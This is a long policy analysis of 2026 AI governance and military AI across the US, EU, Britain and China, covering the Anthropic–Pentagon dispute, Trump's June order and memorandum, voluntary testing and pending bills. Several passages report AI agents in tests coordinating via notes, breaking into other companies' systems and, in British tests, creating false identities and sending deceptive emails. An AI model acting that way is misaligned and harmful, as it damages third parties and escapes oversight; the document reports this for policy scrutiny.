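Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. By his account, the two sides largely agreed on what the military should do but disagreed about who decides. But "all lawful uses" allows more than Parnell's statement suggests, because Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that select their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

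The law on surveillance also has gaps. Amodei argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that legislators never considered. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of phones from a data broker. Its analysts could once follow only a few of the owners, but a model could go through all the records and list who went to a protest, a clinic or a mosque.

Anthropic's case also rests on a supplier's ordinary freedom to decide what it sells and on what terms. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon was likewise free to choose another vendor. Anthropic argued that language models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, because a reader can catch an error in a report, but the same error in a weapon could kill somebody before anyone noticed. The company based this judgement on its own training and testing, and Lin did not have to decide whether it was correct.

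Government lawyers argued at a hearing in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has trouble evaluating them, Fortune reported. If so, it is hard for the Pentagon to rule out hidden sabotage, but also to establish that a model is fit to choose targets.

A developer's knowledge of its product gives the military good reason to consider its warnings, but is a weaker reason to let it make the final decision, especially on surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was partly moral. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

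### The pledge to pause

On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it maintains under the Seoul commitments. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for more capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

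Anthropic gave a commercial reason for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if the company stopped building new models while competitors pushed ahead. An unnamed source told CNN that the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks, but may have had an interest in saying so. A link is easy to imagine, because the Pentagon wants the newest models without delay and would have little use for a supplier that might stop building them.

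The court record gives that denial some support. Lin's account of the negotiations describes a dispute over limits on use, and neither Hegseth's ultimatum nor the complaints she quotes from Michael's memorandum concern the pause. The pledge governed whether Anthropic would build a model, not the disputed question of what a customer could do with a finished one, so dropping it gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. Two days later Anthropic rejected his demands, risking billions of dollars in revenue. The company could still have dropped the pledge to look cooperative while it resisted on the limits, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

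Anthropic has since slowed down without a binding pledge. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced six extra weeks of adjustment for each new model before large-scale training, according to a Romanian report based on Agence France-Presse (Dima, 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*). The company had also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. It estimated its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months, so one such delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Anthropic will review the measure in January and may extend it.

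## June to December 2026: voluntary testing and faster military adoption in the United States

In June 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court, President Trump signed two documents that set federal policy towards frontier AI developers. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, deals with the dangers of new models, above all their ability to break into computers, and sets up testing that developers may decline. The memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, deals with the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Suppliers that resist its terms can lose their government contracts. The two documents involve many of the same companies.

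### Two orders in one week

| | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | May ask whether a model is "covered", and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Supply models on terms that leave them no power to disable a system in use, or to change it without approval |
| If a company refuses | No penalty in the order | Agencies are to end its contracts if it repeatedly acts against the policy |
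| Who decides | The director of the NSA, on which models are covered | Agency heads, who may grant exceptions of up to a year |
| Testing | Classified tests of cyber capabilities | Tests of security and performance for the systems that agencies adopt |
| Secret parts | The tests and the threshold | An annex, due within 90 days |
| Effect on other rules | Gives no authority for compulsory licensing of models | Cancels Biden's Memorandum 25 and requires a new Directive 3000.09 within 90 days |

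In the White House order, Trump credited the industry's growth to his removal of Biden's rules and refused to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". In the White House memorandum, he complained that earlier administrations had slowed the military's adoption of AI and fostered "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". His objection to regulation is one that officials promoting the industry would make, but in the memorandum he was complaining as a customer, three months after the break with Anthropic, whose models had been well established in classified work.

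Trump's rejection of licensing applied only to the order's section on frontier models, which he ruled out as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order's closing section expressly preserves powers that Congress had granted under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such a power ten days later.

The memorandum lets agencies end contracts for reasons other than an attempt to switch off a military system. The policy that suppliers must respect also covers censorship, unlawful surveillance and "ideological bias", which Trump did not define. An agency might therefore act against a company because officials dislike its model's answers, although the agency would need to show a repeated pattern of conduct. Agencies may also terminate for default, which normally means the supplier has broken the contract and may have to pay the extra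 cost of a replacement. An agency head who grants an exception must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

When Trump cancelled Memorandum 25 and its guidance, he also removed Biden's list of forbidden uses, including the ban on taking humans out of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy and the classified annex, and either could restore some limits. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, calls the remaining language on constitutional rights lip service. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law, but several of Biden's bans had the same weakness.

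### Who tests the models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been the main federal contact for voluntary model testing since 2024. In the June order, Trump gave the lead on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The Commerce Department only advises them, through CAISI's parent agency. The order lists whom the NSA's director must consult before deciding which models are covered, and the list includes other Pentagon officials but not the Commerce Department.

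| | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Commerce | Pentagon |
| Basis for testing | Agreements with developers | The June order and memorandum |
| Dangers tested for | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse; flaws and foreign influence in foreign models | Cyber capabilities |
| Consequence of a result | Advice to the developer | May make the model a "covered frontier model" |
| Who learns the result | The developer and sometimes the public | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
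| Other interest in the models | Promotes the American industry | Uses such models itself |

CAISI kept its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and signed more in 2026. The early agreements let it examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency. Testing was therefore partly secret before the NSA took a larger role.

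There are good reasons to involve the NSA. Its staff know how professional attackers work, and they can compare a model's abilities with secret techniques. A published test would also show criminals which models were worth stealing, and developers might train their models to do well or badly on it. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, which gives it a reason to leave some software flaws unrepaired.

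Trump partly addressed this conflict in the order by creating a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate their repair. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the NSA and others. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

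The NSA's tests also leave out biological dangers, so a model that is weak at hacking but dangerous in biology could fall below the NSA's threshold. CAISI can test for biological dangers, but only with the developer's agreement.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented its framework for voluntary review to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, drawing on press reports and people familiar with the discussions. According to these accounts, the framework covers a model if its developer keeps the weights private, its capabilities are state of the art and it poses a national-security risk. One of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined what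 counts as state of the art or as a national-security risk.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. That would exclude the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer to give the NSA early access. Excluding American open-weight models is harder to justify, because their developers cannot recall the weights after release, which makes testing beforehand especially valuable. Smaller companies that make such models benefit from avoiding a review, but they may lose customers to a competitor whose closed model appears to have government approval.

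Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but leaves little time to correct a serious problem. During the review, the model is to stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of access, and the developer's employees would have only limited use of it. That could reduce the risk from internal use for up to 30 days, but not in the months before the review.

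Models can be dangerous during those months. OpenAI's researchers traced their agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to behaviour that began in early May. During tests of an unreleased model, agents struggling with security tasks started leaving one another notes. They later shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. A government review just before launch would have come too late to prevent this. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, after a contractor mistakenly gave the model internet access. Earlier incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI had also involved testing.

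### The June directive to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all customers. A ban based on nationality is hard to apply to an online service, because an email address and a credit card do not prove citizenship. It would also exclude a French engineer working in San Francisco, whether as a customer or as an Anthropic employee.

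The directive did not contradict the text of the June order, in which Trump had only declined to create a licensing power. But it had much the same effect as refusing a licence, and it was harder to contest. The government did not publish its reasons, so other developers could not tell which capability had caused it to act. If officials relied on the 2018 export-control statute, as seems likely, Anthropic would also have had limited recourse to the courts, because Congress exempted decisions under that law from the usual judicial review of agency action.

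The ban was no longer complete by July, when a foreign government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos 5. The test alone doesn't show whether the Commerce Department had withdrawn the directive, narrowed it or made an exception for an ally.

Export control is a crude way to make AI models safe. As written, the directive barred a British hospital from using the models but allowed an American criminal to use them. That changed only because Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone. The department can attach conditions to export licences, so it could in principle require tests before a company could serve foreign customers. For a company with customers worldwide, that would come close to the compulsory licensing that Trump had declined to authorise.

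### Dates for the Accord

In the White House Accord of 29 September, six companies made safety promises about their internal practices, which the August framework mostly leaves out. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

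As CNA (2026) reported, administration officials and the companies agreed on several dates when they met on 3 December:

- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls;
- by the same day, it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

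The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas, and to ensure that they do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". That wording closely describes the summer's incidents, which no earlier American promise had addressed so directly. But the standards are internal, so one company's minimum may be lower than another's. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so auditors could help write them. Their help could be useful, but it would make them less independent when judging whether the standards are good enough.

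CNA's account mentions no duty to publish the auditors' findings and no penalty for missing a deadline. Once the first deadlines pass, it will be easy to check whether companies have hired auditors, but it will take longer to find out whether an auditor can make a company stop a profitable project.

### What officials can require, publish and stop

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that all the companies at the August meeting accepted the framework, and that when a company cooperates, the engineers who built the model help the testers. A law might have taken Congress years to pass. CAISI's earlier work also shows that a company may repair a flaw quickly once a tester reports it. Whether voluntary testing is enough depends on what happens when a company refuses to cooperate or disputes a bad result.

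| Instrument | Can officials require a test? | Can the public see the result? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the June order | No | The tests are classified | No |
| CAISI's agreements | Only as far as the company has agreed | Sometimes, though officials reportedly paused public reports in 2026 | No |
| White House Accord | No; the company hires its own auditor | No known duty to publish | No |
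| Export controls | Perhaps, as a condition of a licence | Normally no | They can bar access by foreigners, which may lead a company to withdraw the model |
| Pentagon contracts | Yes, for the systems it buys | Seldom | No; the Pentagon can only refuse to buy |

Suppose the developer of Alder, the imaginary model that finds software flaws, gives the government its 30 days. On the twentieth day, NSA testers discover that Alder can break into the control systems of power stations. They can tell the developer, warn the electricity companies and ask for a postponement. If the developer refuses, the framework gives officials no power to stop the release. They would have to ask the Commerce Department for an export ban, as in June, or find another law that applies. If the developer had never submitted Alder, officials might learn of the problem only after its release.

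The voluntary scheme therefore depends on compulsory powers outside it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance. A developer that has seen a competitor lose access to its market has a strong reason to submit its own models. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter regulation, objected to the same secrecy, arguing that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents.

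Both complaints are justified, because the published policy gives the government too little power, while a directive that nobody outside can examine gives it a great deal. Some results have to remain secret, but the government could publish its definition of a covered model without revealing how to attack a power station. The British institute published a summary of its July tests, in which Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Publishing the summary at least lets other laboratories check their own testing arrangements.

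### Testing what the Pentagon buys

The government can demand tests as a customer that it can't demand as a regulator, and it was buying more AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put frontier AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". In the June memorandum, Trump gave agencies 120 days to change their procurement procedures so that staff could get the newest models from several suppliers soon after the public did. He gave the NSA and the intelligence agencies the same 120 days to draft standard methods for testing such systems. Both deadlines fell on 3 October, so the timetable didn't require agencies to finish the testing methods before speeding up purchases.

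GAO, Congress's auditor, examined how the Pentagon was handling its AI projects in a report of 14 October. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300. The projects included systems that identify targets and process surveillance data. Most had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

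Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems, which may mean testing was working. But the answers about monitoring suggest the department may struggle to meet the June memorandum's requirement that people be able to monitor the systems they use. The 2021 tenets are not binding. The division that teaches staff about them had filled only three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify who oversees the work.

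The Pentagon also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The same budget included the $74 billion request for drones and other autonomous systems. Military interest in AI can create demand for better testing, as the memorandum shows, but here the Pentagon proposed cutting funds for testing while asking for more weapons.

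The new Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons was due by 3 September. On 12 June, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' use of human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in July. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for a modest revision of the directive's terms. As of early December, there was no known public announcement of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the directive internally, so it is too early to say that Trump loosened the rules on autonomous weapons, although he did order the revision in a document meant to speed AI adoption.

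### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. The armed services had been buying drones and robots separately, and he said the Pentagon's purchasing system could not keep up with changes on the battlefield. Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the command is to have powers similar to those of a military service. Until the command is set up, a one-year effort called Project Agincourt will bring together soldiers, engineers and companies to develop equipment quickly.

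Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat". Combat shows how a machine performs against an enemy who adapts, and Ukraine's experience suggests that rapid modification is valuable. Errors in combat also do the most harm. Testing there can satisfy Directive 3000.09 only if senior officials have reviewed and approved the weapon first.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the main dates from a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. Project leaders were to consult Congress by 31 December, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the project leaders expect Hegseth to delegate powers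 he already has.

Vincent writes that Congress must pass a law to authorise a new command of this kind, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did when he re-established Space Command in 2019. On that analysis, the Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the wider powers over budgets and purchasing might need a new law. Without that law, Hegseth could have a headquarters that lacks the independent purchasing authority that was the main reason for creating it.

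The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command in its defence bill, with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. An organisation set up to spread autonomous weapons would therefore help judge whether they work. The House had no such provision. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about support for the command in the final bill. The army's acting secretary had already ordered a new command for autonomous systems on 1 October, and told the army to speed up the fielding of equipment, including autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, by fiscal 2028.

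### Bills in Congress

Congress could make some of these arrangements binding. Members had proposed rules both for the Pentagon's own use of AI and for frontier developers.

| Bill | Main provision | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Human control of autonomous weapons; a ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Committee finished its draft on 10 June; final text unsettled in early December |
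| Coons–Reed bill | Similar rules on military AI | Introduced 8 June; main basis of the committee's text |
| Kelly–Subramanyam bill | Rules on military AI | Committee adopted substantial parts |
| Gillibrand bill | A ban on AI for targeting nuclear weapons | Introduced 2 June; ban absent from the committee's text |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Security and incident reports from large Pentagon AI contractors | Proposed in the Senate by October |
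| FRONTIER Act | Civilian-led federal oversight of frontier AI | New in August |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Compulsory evaluation of certain models before deployment | Proposed in 2025; pending in July 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency and security testing for frontier models | Discussion draft in July 2026 |

The Senate committee's text is the most detailed on weapons. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its attack. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to choose targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. The text would also write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so Hegseth could no longer abolish the review by revising his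 own directive.

Republicans on the committee accepted this text, which came largely from Democrats. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, so the text isn't an attempt to keep the Pentagon away from such weapons. The Arms Control Association points out that the text protects Americans from surveillance less specifically than several other Democratic bills. A limit on such surveillance was one of the two over which Anthropic and the Pentagon had split.

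Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to use the Pentagon's buying power to get safety information. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes their bill, which would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to report serious security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would have to report significant flaws or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of deciding that the problem was material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

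Much of the information that would go to the Pentagon under the bill is information a civilian safety regulator would want, including cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. Whether the duty applies would also depend on whether officials count a contract's ceiling or the money committed, two amounts that differed widely in OpenAI's 2025 agreement.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to put civilians in charge. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan, said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She objects to the institution Trump chose in June, the NSA, so a larger budget for its tests would not resolve her objection. Members will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027. Democrats, who wrote most of the proposals on military AI, will then control Congress, but Trump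 can still veto what they pass.

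## 2025–2026: AI rules and defence programmes in the EU, Britain and China

The European Commission gained the power to fine frontier AI developers while the US Congress was still debating binding rules for them. Britain promised a law on frontier AI in 2024 but had not introduced one by early December 2026. Since 2023, China has required companies to get regulators' approval for public chatbots, mainly to control political content. Britain and China were also bringing AI into their armed forces, and the EU was helping its members do the same.

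### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise developers for ignoring them during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and tell developers to reduce risks. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

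Most large developers chose to comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies with the most capable models promise to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They must send the AI Office a safety report on each such model by the time they release it. They also agree to send a first report on a serious incident within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If thieves copied the weights of the imaginary model Alder, its developer would have five days to tell the AI Office. The Banks–Gillibrand bill in the US Senate would allow 72 hours to tell the Pentagon.

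OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Meta still has to obey the Act and must convince the AI Office that its own methods of complying are good enough. Mistral had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments. Under the code, it must submit one to the AI Office if any of its models is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", but it need not publish the full text.

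France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep these duties out of the Act. In November 2023 they proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, because they feared that stricter rules would put European companies at a disadvantage to American ones. Mistral lobbied for a similar result. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the final Act included them.

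### The Omnibus

The first substantive amendment of the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 in a package to simplify digital rules, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The amendment, usually called the Omnibus, changed some of the Act's dates and added two bans.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
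|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

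The delay therefore did little to help frontier developers, except where they also sell finished high-risk products. An analysis in National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office what Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) calls "significantly expanded supervisory powers". The Commission had proposed that the Office, rather than national authorities, supervise products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

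One of the two reasons supporters gave for the delay was practical. Technical standards, guidelines and national authorities were not ready, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants must show that the software is accurate and robust, and without a standard it has to guess how much testing is enough. The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once standards were available, and no later than the new dates. Legislators preferred a fixed timetable, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

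The other reason was competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties only. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists a lighter regulatory burden among the amendment's aims. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. But 127 civil-society groups warned in November 2025 that the wider package would roll back people's digital rights.

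Defence is a poor explanation for the delay. The Act already exempted military systems, so European armies gained nothing directly from a later start. Police and border agencies gained more, because many of their systems count as high-risk and the duties on those now apply sixteen months later. Airbus and Mistral both sell to armed forces, and lighter civilian rules can benefit military products built on civilian ones, but the companies' letter was about Europe's ability to compete.

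When the Commission wanted to relax rules for defence, it said so openly, and nobody had to disguise a military request as a civilian one. In June 2025 it proposed a separate "defence readiness" package, under which national authorities would have to decide on permits for defence projects within 60 days.

### Defence loans and Mistral's military contract

Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection persuaded European governments to finance weapons together. In May 2025 they approved SAFE, which offers up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, including AI. Contractors supplying AI and other complex equipment must be able to change its design without restrictions imposed from outside the participating countries. Trump made a similar demand in NSPM-11, but his followed the dispute with an American supplier, Anthropic, while European governments mainly want protection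 from foreign suppliers and governments.

In October 2025 the Commission also proposed a European network of sensors and weapons to detect and destroy drones. It wanted the network partly working by the end of 2026 and complete a year later. National armed forces would have to buy and operate most of it.

France is the clearest European case of an army working with its own country's frontier developer. In 2024 the armed forces ministry set up an agency for military AI with about €300 million a year, and then bought a classified supercomputer for it. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services. The models run on French infrastructure. This gives the ministry much of the independence from its supplier that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic. Mistral and the French forces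 have had no comparable public dispute over limits on use.

In 2023, more than two years before this agreement, France resisted binding duties on general-purpose models on industrial policy grounds. In the same negotiations, it cited security when it demanded the exemption for its police and intelligence services. French ministers evidently wanted both a successful AI company and freedom for the security services.

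### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to legislate for the handful of companies that build frontier models. That July, in the speech setting out the government's programme, King Charles said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The table shows what became of the promise.

| Date | What happened | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Technology secretary Peter Kyle planned to make voluntary testing agreements binding and the safety institute independent | Voluntary promises were not enough |
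| February 2025 | Ministers postponed the bill | A wish to stay close to Trump and keep AI companies in Britain |
| June 2025 | They postponed it again, by at least a year | A broader bill that would also deal with copyright |
| March 2026 | A promised consultation had still not appeared | No detailed reason |
| September 2026 | No movement under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham | No detailed reason |
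| October 2026 | The AI minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary" | Cyberattacks by AI agents |
| December 2026 | Burnham's office called for international rules and named no frontier AI bill | AI that might soon improve itself |

The reason in the table for February 2025 comes from the Guardian, which relied on unnamed Labour sources. Copyright was a real problem for ministers, who had spent months fighting the House of Lords over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work. A separate safety bill would have given peers another chance to raise the subject. But a government that wanted safety rules quickly could have dealt with safety and copyright separately.

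Neither explanation concerns the needs of British forces. The reports linked staying close to Washington to trade and investment, although it could also have helped defence, since Britain depends on American intelligence and equipment. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported an AI regulator and 90% wanted approval before companies train frontier models, so public opinion was not the obstacle either.

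Kyle said at the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Lord Holmes and other parliamentarians kept asking for the bill. A March 2026 opinion article in Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King’s Speech*, pointed out that ministers had listed frontier AI among the subjects that need new legislation.

After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, ministers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, and would extend them to data centres. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, planned amendments on loss of control and on reporting serious incidents and near misses. He also told developers not to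 release a system if they could not control its risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). This was advice, since no British law lets him stop a release on those grounds.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She thought even the duty to report incidents might apply only to victims. Under such a rule, if Alder broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report the attack within 24 hours, but the company that built Alder might not have to report it at all.

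In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill defines such a system as one able to damage the United Kingdom's security by making human authorities ineffective. Here, national security is an argument for stricter rules. The government does not support the bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a broader AI law and that the government rejected a "kill switch" for use in emergencies.

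Burnham sounded more alarmed than his predecessors. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI might be close to improving itself with little human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four "guardrails" he wants other governments to accept:

- AI follows human wishes, and people can notice a failure and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
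- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes for an agreement on them during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Britain could already require incident reports and independent checks from companies that sell models there, which were roughly the subjects of the bill Kyle described in 2024. Ministers do have an argument for seeking international agreement first. The leading developers are American, and the Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. A British law could not have forced an American company to share an unreleased model when its own government had forbidden it. The AI Security Institute had resumed its tests by October.

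### The Strategic Defence Review and the AI companies

British plans for military AI moved faster than the bill. The Strategic Defence Review, led by former NATO secretary-general George Robertson, was published in June 2025. It called greater use of autonomy and AI an immediate priority, and the government accepted all 62 of its recommendations. For the army, it proposed a mix of 20% crewed vehicles and aircraft, 40% reusable drones and similar systems, and 40% single-use weapons such as shells and attack drones. The review's digital network linking sensors to weapons is due in 2027.

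In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued an internal directive on dependable AI, which requires its teams to assess risks and name the people responsible for a system throughout its life. British policy also rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate" human involvement, which is about as flexible as the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In one respect, British soldiers who adopt an AI system have more binding instructions about its safety than the companies that develop frontier models.

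The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. None is legally binding. Under OpenAI's, the two sides were to explore the use of its models in public services, including justice, education, and defence and security. They were also to discuss investment in British data centres and share more information about safety with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI therefore appears in the same document as an investor, a supplier and a company under examination. This arrangement gives officials better access to information, but also gives them reasons to avoid legislation the company would oppose.

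The memorandum with OpenAI comes closest to linking British military demand with British policy on frontier AI, but the link is weak. Defence is one of several possible uses, and ministers had already postponed the bill twice before signing the memorandum.

### China's rules on public AI services

China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Companies must use lawful sources of training data, protect users' personal information, and remove illegal content. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, it cannot lawfully open a chatbot to the Chinese public until regulators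 are satisfied. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 such services.

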